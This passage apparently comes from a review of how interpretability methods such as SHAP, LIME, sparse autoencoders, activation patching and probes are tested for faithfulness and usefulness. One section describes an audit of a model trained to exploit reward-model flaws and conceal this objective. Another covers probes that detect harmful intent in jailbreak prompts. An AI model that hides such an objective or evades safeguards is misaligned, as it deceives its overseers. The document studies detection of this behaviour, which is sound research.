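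This considerably weakens the case against SHAP. The experiment shows that what matters to a sentiment probe is a poor guide to what matters to the language model, but it doesn't show that SHAP explains the probe badly. A fairer test would apply SHAP to GPT-2's own preference between the two words and compare the scores with the effects of the same interventions. The influence scores of Ameisen and colleagues, which describe the model's own computation, matched ablation effects much more closely, though on a different model and task. The warning about agreement still holds, because several methods can agree while all explaining the wrong function.

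Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to others. They then tested whether SHAP gave higher scores to the learned features that had changed than to randomly chosen ones, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. The researchers suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many learned features, so no single one stands out.

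The position of the edit is another possible explanation. The added clause comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the SAE reads the activations, while a deleted word could be anywhere. The 0.792 is also less impressive because SHAP scores averaged over other reviews did equally well. Those averages contain no information about the inserted word, so scores may do well on this test partly because they pick out learned features that are often active.

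### Blurring part of an aircraft or suppressing a learned feature

The choice of what to remove can matter as much as the choice of score. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compares removing part of an image with removing a learned feature. The image classifier identified 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. It divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid, and Sharma trained an SAE on the activations at the grid positions in the classifier's last stage.

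Sharma picked eight learned features that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cockpits, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each one, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and intervened in several ways:

| Intervention | Average fall in the correct aircraft's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
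| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the learned feature at that patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the learned feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

Blurring the regions the SAE found did much more damage than blurring random regions, so those regions do affect the classifier's output. But suppressing a learned feature everywhere had only about 2% of the effect of blurring the larger region. Sharma attributes this to the classifier combining evidence from many learned features and places, so that no single one decides the outcome.

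That is plausible, but the interventions also differ greatly in size. Blurring a patch and its neighbours affects up to 9 of the 49 grid positions and every learned feature active there, while suppression removes one of 8,192 learned features. The model then averages over the grid, which reduces a change at one position to a forty-ninth of its size. Suppressing all the learned features active in the region would be a better comparison. Sharma recommends testing related groups together.

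The results also varied among the eight learned features. Blurring the larger region changed 54% of predictions for a feature that mostly responds to the fairings under a wing, but only 4% for one that mostly responds to the landing gear of Boeing 737s. The blurring experiment shows which part of a photograph matters. It does not show that the classifier uses the learned feature that led Sharma to that part, because blurring also removes everything else there.

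### Attributions on learned features in a clinical model

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, combined all three kinds of tool in one system. They trained a language model to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from text generated from patients' records, and it distinguished patients from healthy people with 72% accuracy. They calculated attribution scores with six methods, including a version of SHAP, both with and without an SAE on the model's last layer. With the SAE, they traced the scores of its learned features back to the input words. Another network, the optimiser, merged the six sets of scores into one explanation.

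With the SAE, the optimiser's explanations changed much less when the researchers made small changes to the input. For Alzheimer's patients, instability fell from 5.05 to 1.62. The explanations also became less concentrated on a few words, with sparseness falling from 0.42 to 0.27. The SAE barely changed the stability of explanations from the gradient-based formulas, including SHAP's.

Stability is useful to a doctor, but it is not evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that highlighted the same words for every patient would be perfectly stable. The researchers also trained the optimiser partly on the stability and sparseness measures they used to judge it. The system uses UMAP in an optional penalty that pushes the map of the scores towards a straight line. The nearly straight pattern in the plots is therefore partly a result of the penalty and is not in itself a finding about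 the disease.

Mamalakis and colleagues also checked the explanations by giving ChatGPT the highest-scoring half of the tokens. Without the SAE, the optimiser highlighted artefacts such as instruction counts and label-like patterns. With the SAE, the highlighted tokens pointed to signs of cognitive decline and demographic risk factors. The researchers count this in favour of the SAE. However, the model may really have relied on the artefacts, as the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" in LIME's explanation. The explanation without the SAE would then be more faithful, even though it looks less medical.

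None of these checks measures whether suppressing the highlighted learned features changes the diagnosis. One of the six scores comes from removing parts of the model, but the researchers used that score to build the explanation, not to test it.

### Backup pathways

Intervening on part of a network can also mislead, because the rest of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to produce such backups.

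A backup can hide a unit's role when that unit is ablated. Suppose the output is h + g, where g = ReLU(1 − h). If h is 1, g is 0 and the output is 1. Ablating h by setting it to 0 raises g to 1, so the output is still 1, although h supplied all of it in the original run. If the researcher holds g at its original value of 0 while ablating h, the output falls to 0.

Both experiments are correct, but they measure different things. Letting g respond when h is removed shows the effect of deleting h from the network, because g will also respond in the edited network. Holding g fixed shows what produced the original output. Comparing the two results shows that g compensates when h is removed.

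*The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of the most likely next word. If they lower it less when an ablation has already reduced it, the ablation will again understate how much the removed part contributed.

The aircraft results probably arose because many learned features were already providing evidence at the same time. Backups that switch on later cannot explain them, because little besides averaging and the final classification comes after the stage where Sharma intervened.

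### Patches that create an effect

The opposite mistake is to find an effect that the network did not produce in normal use. Network A, for example, outputs h and ignores k, which records a steady income. It refuses both an applicant who meets neither condition and one who has only a steady income. Both have h = 0, but k is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

Now patch the first applicant's activations with the second's. Instead of patching whole units, a researcher can patch along any direction, such as an equal mixture of h and k:

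| What the researcher patches | h | k | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both units | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the direction "h plus k" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the direction "h minus k" | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Copying the applicant's entire internal state doesn't change the output, but patching only the direction "h plus k" raises it. The two applicants differ in k, which doesn't affect the output, and have the same value of h, which does. Patching the mixed direction raises the output because it uses the difference in k to change h. The increase therefore doesn't show that this direction carries information about income to the decision.

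Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this problem in a language model. They call a direction like k "disconnected". They call one like h "dormant" because it could change the output but does not differ between the two inputs. The model had to name the person who receives something in a sentence about two people. A trained direction in one MLP layer seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer hardly contributed to the task. Patching the direction scored 46.7% on their measure of the effect, while patching the whole layer scored −8%.

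Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in MLP layers. An MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so it has many disconnected directions, which are patterns of neuron activation that cancel out before they reach the rest of the model. But patching is not always misleading. In the residual stream, they found a direction for the same information and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's components.

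Patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a common method of editing facts in a model's weights. An edit can therefore change what the model outputs about a fact even if the edited layer never stored it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

Other researchers dispute the claim that the patch activated a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer an account that doesn't depend on settling this. For small changes, the effect of patching along a direction d of length 1 is approximately

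(w · d) × (d · Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the two internal states and w is the gradient of the output. Over a complete set of directions at right angles to one another, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. In network A, the effects of 1/2 and −1/2 add up to 0.

Researchers usually train such a direction with distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until the patched model gives the other input's answer. The standard objective keeps improving as the effect grows, so training tends to produce directions whose effect exceeds that of the whole. In network A, training would produce "h plus k", the direction that raises the output most.

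Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, in many language models, patching a trained direction can have a larger effect than replacing the entire input or internal state. On a film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one trained direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect of replacing the input. Inside the networks, patching trained directions had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most of the places they tested, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

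They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of any trained direction. This is a sensible check because copying a state involves no training. It doesn't settle every case, since the parts of a state may have real effects that cancel out, and patching one position misses information that reaches the output through other positions. But a bigger effect alone is no longer a reason to prefer a trained direction.

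The Dallas swap is less exposed to this problem, because the transcoder learned its features by imitating the model's MLPs, and nobody trained the California group to produce "Sacramento". However, Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried interventions over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which also favours large results. Reporting the effect for every range would show how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

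## Trials on practical tasks: finding spurious cues, classifying and auditing

An intervention can show that a learned feature affects a model's output, but not that knowing about the feature is useful. To test usefulness, researchers choose a task, such as finding a flaw in a model, and compare the explanation method with the simplest tool that could do the same task.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

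LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", an ordinary word anyone could see in the messages. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations of image classifiers also reveal spurious cues that the user does not already suspect.

They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class that had the cue in training, they counted the model as relying on the cue. They counted a model as sound if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% switched.

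The trial tested three kinds of explanation, but not LIME or SHAP. The first was saliency maps from four gradient-based methods. The second was TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which starts from a user-supplied concept, such as stripes. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of examples that show the concept from those of random examples. It then measures how often moving the activations in the concept's direction would raise a class's score. The third was a ranking of the training images by their influence on a prediction.

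For the saliency maps, the researchers knew what a perfect explanation would look like when a model relied on the tag: a map that highlights the tag and nothing else. They measured how closely the real maps resembled it, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. All the images in this comparison contained the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays: model relies on tag | Hand X-rays: sound model | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: sound model |
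|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also partly highlighted it when the model did not. For the dog classifier, the perfect "tag only" map was slightly more similar to the gradient map of the sound model, which did not rely on the tag, than to the gradient map of the model that did. Someone who saw a highlighted tag could therefore easily reject a sound model. All four methods worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

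An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of sound and flawed models on such images, and concluded that the maps gave no warning of the tag. But for hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, which they class as weak. The maps did differ, but an engineer would not normally have a sound copy of the model for comparison. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the choice of images matters as much as the choice of method.

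The researchers also showed explanations of a dog classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues and asked everyone how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: flawed model | Warned: sound model | Warned: flawed model |
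|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only warned participants who saw TCAV results rejected the flawed model. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered unwarned participants' ratings of it by one point, but a median rating of 3 would not stop a hospital or a company from using a model. Seeing influential training images made people equally lukewarm about both models.

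*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare all kinds of explanation on unknown cues, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some of them can help. The disagreement is partly about how to measure success, since an explanation may contain information about a cue that a person would not notice.

### Removing a cue without labels for it

After a spurious cue is found, someone still has to stop the model from using it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to do this by removing SAE features from a classifier that infers people's professions from short biographies.

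The researchers trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label just as well as profession did. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They estimated each learned feature's effect from gradients and found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy. They read the text that most activated each feature and the words it promoted, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They call this procedure SHIFT.

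| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck, an alternative method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 learned features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
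| SHIFT, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on gender is how often the classifier's answer would correctly predict a person's gender, so 50% is ideal. SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. After retraining, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, although Marks and colleagues had used no labels that separate gender from profession. They could not run SHIFT with neurons because they found essentially none of them interpretable. Even when they used gender labels to choose which neurons to remove, the result was much worse than SHIFT's.

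This is one of the best results for learned features on a practical task, but Marks later acknowledged in an online exchange that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than expected, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated cues. Deleting words would not help with a cue that isn't tied to particular words, such as a writing style. SHIFT would have to work on cues like that to be more useful than deleting words, and the biography experiment does not test whether it does.

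The trial also differs from the one with the dog classifier in that the researchers who judged the 67 features had planted the cue themselves, so they already knew it was gender. The participants whom Adebayo and colleagues had not warned did not know what to look for. Marks makes no strong claim about discovering cues here, and considers the main achievement to be removing a known cue without data that isolates it.

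### Four methods on the same two classifiers

*Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (Marmello, 2025), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, applied LIME, SHAP, TCAV and SAEs to the same two models. Both were versions of RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification. One identified which of six programming languages a piece of code was written in, with over 99.9% accuracy. The other sorted web requests into 21 categories, most of them kinds of cyberattack, and did well on its training data but badly on new requests.

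Using LIME and SHAP, Marmello quickly found possible spurious cues that could then be checked. The second classifier labelled one request as an attempt to reach forbidden directories, and LIME attributed this mainly to the word "filename". When Marmello deleted the word, the classifier changed its label to "Other". For another request, the classifier relied almost entirely on "php", which shows that a request involves a PHP file but not that it is an attack.

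The scores were less informative when Marmello averaged them over 360 pieces of code to see how the first classifier worked in general. The top words were mostly rare names such as "GomegaMatcher" rather than programming-language keywords. Marmello concludes that LIME and SHAP cannot explain a model's global behaviour. However, the averaging may have caused this result, because a word that appears once with a high score can outrank a keyword that matters moderately in hundreds of examples. Summing the scores would have favoured words that matter often.

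TCAV did worst. Marmello tried three ways of adapting it to texts of different lengths, and with two of them no concept passed the significance test. Some concepts passed with the third, but the words highlighted for them generally did not match. For example, the top tokens for "comment" did not come from comments in the code.

Some of the features the SAEs learned were recognisable, including one for a common attack that inserts scripts into web pages. Marmello used UMAP to reduce the features' directions to ten dimensions and looked for clusters, but this did not reliably group similar features. Ranking tokens by how specifically they activated a feature worked better, and brought up programming keywords and fragments of database attacks.

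Marmello rates SAEs the most effective of the four methods for understanding a model as a whole. The main evidence is that deleting the words that most activated a chosen feature changed more predictions than deleting random words. But deleting words changes the input, not the learned feature, so it shows that those words matter, which LIME also measures. One feature that Marmello chose for "throw" and "raise" also responded to "end" and "def", and deleting those words strongly affected predictions of Ruby, a language that uses both. Neither classifier had a planted shortcut, so the four methods could not be checked against a known correct answer. The clearest shortcut in the thesis, "filename", was found with LIME, while the SAEs took days to train.

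### Detecting a known concept

A user who knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it can train an ordinary probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve on such probes, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a person wrote a text. For each task, they picked the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a classifier on those. The main model was Gemma-2-9B.

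Their comparison imitates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. It tests whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, improves the final test score. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average when training examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

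A learned feature for "living room" almost perfectly detected the phrase in English sentences, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. The label would have led a user to think the feature detected the concept of a living room, when it actually detected the English phrase.

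An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes on one data set by using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 19.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.2% when both used only the last token. Much of this apparent advantage came from a weak baseline, because the ordinary methods were still using only the last token. When the researchers also gave them a good way to combine information from the whole text, SAE probes won on 8.7% of the tasks.

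Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to AI safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on some kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. They also included requests that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text.

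An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could fit it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

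Marks objected that this is not a fair test of SAEs, because even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not help a probe generalise. A classifier built from a few concepts will not necessarily work better on new data than one built from many. Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small test like this, with a language model in place of people. On two of their data sets, keeping only the feature that the language model ranked most relevant of eight raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it.

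Another DeepMind result is stronger evidence against the SAE because it does not depend on assuming that simple classifiers generalise better. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. These probes, too, were significantly worse on new jailbreaks than probes on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded some information about harmful intent, or at least made it harder to use.

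### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect concepts in text and steer a model towards them. The concepts came from published labels of SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers (two layers in each of two Gemma models). For each concept, a language model wrote texts containing it, and the supervised methods trained on 144 labelled examples.

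In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model rated how well the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text, each from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that fails on any one of them scores zero. These are the averages over the four layers:

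| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
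| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | – |

Most of the SAEs' disadvantage in detection came from their labels. Choosing features by testing them on labelled examples, rather than by their published labels, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so the detection task was fairly easy. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

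The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but steered worse than an SAE feature, so doing well at one task did not guarantee doing well at the other. The difference between average activations, which takes almost no computation, beat the SAEs at both tasks.

Integrated Gradients had an AUROC below 0.5, which means that texts without the concept scored higher than texts with it more often than not. Gradient times input had an AUROC of 0.246. Reversing its scores would have given 0.754, better than the SAE features chosen by label. The scores therefore contained information about the concept, but an analyst who took a high score as a sign of its presence would usually have been wrong. Attributions are poorly suited to this task in any case, because they are not designed to detect concepts.

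Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the steering result. They used supervision to select and label the features, which brought SAEs close to LoRA's performance on *AxBench*. This suggests that the dictionaries contained useful directions that the original procedure did not find. However, using supervision gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is that they need no labelled examples. LoRA also performed much worse than prompting the model in the original comparison.

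### Discovering an unknown concept

These comparisons all start with a concept that someone has named. *Position* (2025) argues that this is the wrong use for SAEs. Detection and steering require a known concept as input, but researchers may instead want to discover which unforeseen concepts bias a model or predict a patient's health. A linear probe cannot help with discovery until someone supplies labels, while an SAE provides a list of candidate concepts without any.

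The negative studies provide some support for this view. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. They corrected the data before comparing SAEs with linear probes, and the correction probably also helped the probes, which beat the SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a data set of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One learned feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it mainly responded to punctuation. This worked because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

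They rightly conclude that a simple method could have found the same flaw, but they ran it after the SAE had shown them what to look for. Recognising punctuation in a list of top examples is much easier for someone who expects it. A fair comparison would give the two tools to different people who know nothing about the flaw, and record who finds it and how long they take.

Their other example is a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the label were mislabelled. A vote among three language models contradicted 25% of the labels on 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences, and all the methods were about equally accurate overall. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the SAE feature was considerably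 more accurate than logistic regression. A plausible reason is that logistic regression learned from the faulty labels, while the SAE learned its feature without them.

Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that SAEs have a theoretical advantage, because they can list cues separately, whereas an ordinary classifier yields one direction that may blend several. That advantage depends on accurate feature descriptions. A feature that detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989 was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

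Researchers who want to discover concepts have alternatives to SAEs. In the exchange with Marks, another participant compared SAEs to clustering and other ways of finding patterns in unlabelled data. That participant thought SAEs could suggest hypotheses about a model, but wasn't sure whether they do so better than methods that study only inputs and outputs, which don't require training an SAE first.

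### Searching for a hidden objective

An audit directly tests the ability to discover problems, because the auditors do not know what is wrong with the model. In an exercise published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model.

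The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the objective, using a mixture of SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

The fourth team lacked both the SAEs and the training data, so the SAEs alone may not explain the difference. Marks, who took part in the research, later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline in this exercise. Marks took this as evidence that people can understand training data without interpretability tools more easily than expected, and so need such tools less often.

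That conclusion depends on having the training data. An outside auditor who receives only a model's weights cannot search its training documents, but can still train an SAE on its activations. A future exercise could measure what the SAE contributes by giving one team the weights but not the training data, and another team the data but not the weights.

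## Surveys and cases from practice

Auditors in a staged exercise know that something is wrong with the model, but data scientists at work usually get no warning and have to notice problems while doing something else.

### How data scientists read SHAP plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as software might do when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38.

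Five participants used the SHAP software. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input feature, so people can read the model itself. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion about a problem:

| Problem | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the high earners had the age 38 | 4 |
| The data came from 1994 | 10 |
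| One kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two columns recorded the same education | 3 |
| Working hours fell into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Explanations of 20 errors were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The age of the data was easy to notice because the researchers asked directly whether the model would work on current data. On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

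The plots correctly showed the spike at age 38. One participant saw it, couldn't explain it and decided that it made sense. Another ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test and the SHAP plot both reflected the same faulty data, so their agreement was not evidence that the data was sound. A faithful explanation of a model trained on bad data will look odd, and it helps only if someone investigates why.

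Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw plots with labels rearranged so that the least important input features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but no less confident in the explanations and just as willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for deployment.

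Few participants knew what the scores meant. For plots that explained a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the score axis and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many in the second group thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users. The GAM users read their plots more accurately and with less effort, though the two groups saw different models. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the models.

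Survey participants saw ready-made plots and could not explore the data, so they may have done worse than they would on their own projects. However, most of the eleven people the researchers observed also missed the spike, even though they could explore the data.

Users can also read a plot correctly but try to use it to answer a question it can't answer. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an interview study of this mistake. Participants see three kinds of explanation for why an AI system gave a person called Alex a score of 31, and are asked which input features mattered most, whether a given feature raised or lowered the score, and whether increasing it would raise or lower the prediction. No single explanation is enough to answer every question. For example, a SHAP value shows whether a feature raised or lowered Alex's current score, but not whether increasing that feature would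 raise or lower the prediction, as the three income models with identical scores show.

### Choosing between explanations that disagree

Many users run several explanation methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

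The participants expected the methods to pick the same top input features, in the same order and with the same signs. One participant had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one with bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and the other with it counting against. The participants didn't count a difference in the numbers as disagreement, and all but one accepted that LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values are not directly comparable.

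Krishna and colleagues measured how well six explanation methods agreed on several models. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 for individual pixels.

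On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure only how sensitive the model's output is to each input feature, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also depend on the feature's value. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the methods measuring different things, and doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

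Sarpong and Commey propose a way to tell whether two explanation methods really disagree. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, then compares their value functions and baselines, and finally measures each method's approximation error against a longer run. The analyst should report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

The practitioners in the 2022 study chose between explanations less systematically. In an online exercise, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations for predictions about criminal defendants. When they thought a pair disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. They justified their choice by citing a method's theory or publication date in 33% of cases, their intuition about the prediction in 32%, and the rule that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data in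 23%. Intuition is a poor guide here, because it would have led someone to reject LIME's correct finding that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting".

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. This figure is based on the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring something such as faithfulness.

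In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in a newer survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Attribution was the most popular approach, used by 24 of them in 16 versions. Eighteen chose a method partly for its ease of use or good documentation, while 10 mentioned rigorous research. Eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

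Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. The figure is also weak evidence that the explanations were faithful, since participants in Kaur and colleagues' study were confident in plots they had misread.

Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 data sets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important input features, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common. Differences were more frequent when one model was tree-based and the other linear. In one kind of case, sex was among the top three features for the linear model but not for the tree-based one, so a fairness audit would have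 flagged only the linear model.

Both explanations can be correct in such a case, because two models can make the same decision about one person and still compute different functions. If a bank has several equally accurate models that would all refuse an applicant, its choice of model may determine which reason it gives the applicant.

### How scientists read two-dimensional maps

Readers may also see more in a dimensionality reduction map than the method guarantees. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, studied how researchers outside computer science use these methods and counted 21,249 papers that cited one of them. The most cited methods overall were t-SNE, PCA and UMAP, but UMAP was among the top three only in biology and medicine.

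They then read 71 papers closely: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics. PCA was by far the most common method in this sample, so the findings are mostly about PCA. The data ranged from gene activity to consumer survey answers. One physics paper used PCA to plot a hidden layer of a neural network.

In 46 of the 71 papers, the authors compared clusters with one another, and in 34 they gave meaning to the axes or to whole regions of the plot. PCA supports many such readings because its axes are fixed sums of the original measurements, but UMAP and t-SNE do not. Cashman and colleagues found published papers in which authors mistakenly interpreted the distances between clusters on nonlinear maps. They call this common but give no count.

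Authors also used maps more often to confirm hypotheses than to look for new ones. In one example, researchers measured honey samples with an "electronic tongue", plotted the results with PCA, and took the separation between groups as confirmation that the device could tell which flowers the honey came from. Cashman and colleagues object that a two-dimensional plot discards information and suggest training a classifier on all the measurements instead.

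That would be a better test, but the PCA plot is still some evidence, because groups that are separate on it are also separate in the measurements. A gap on a UMAP map would be weaker evidence. Many authors also left out the settings they used, so readers can't check whether they tried several and kept the most convincing map.

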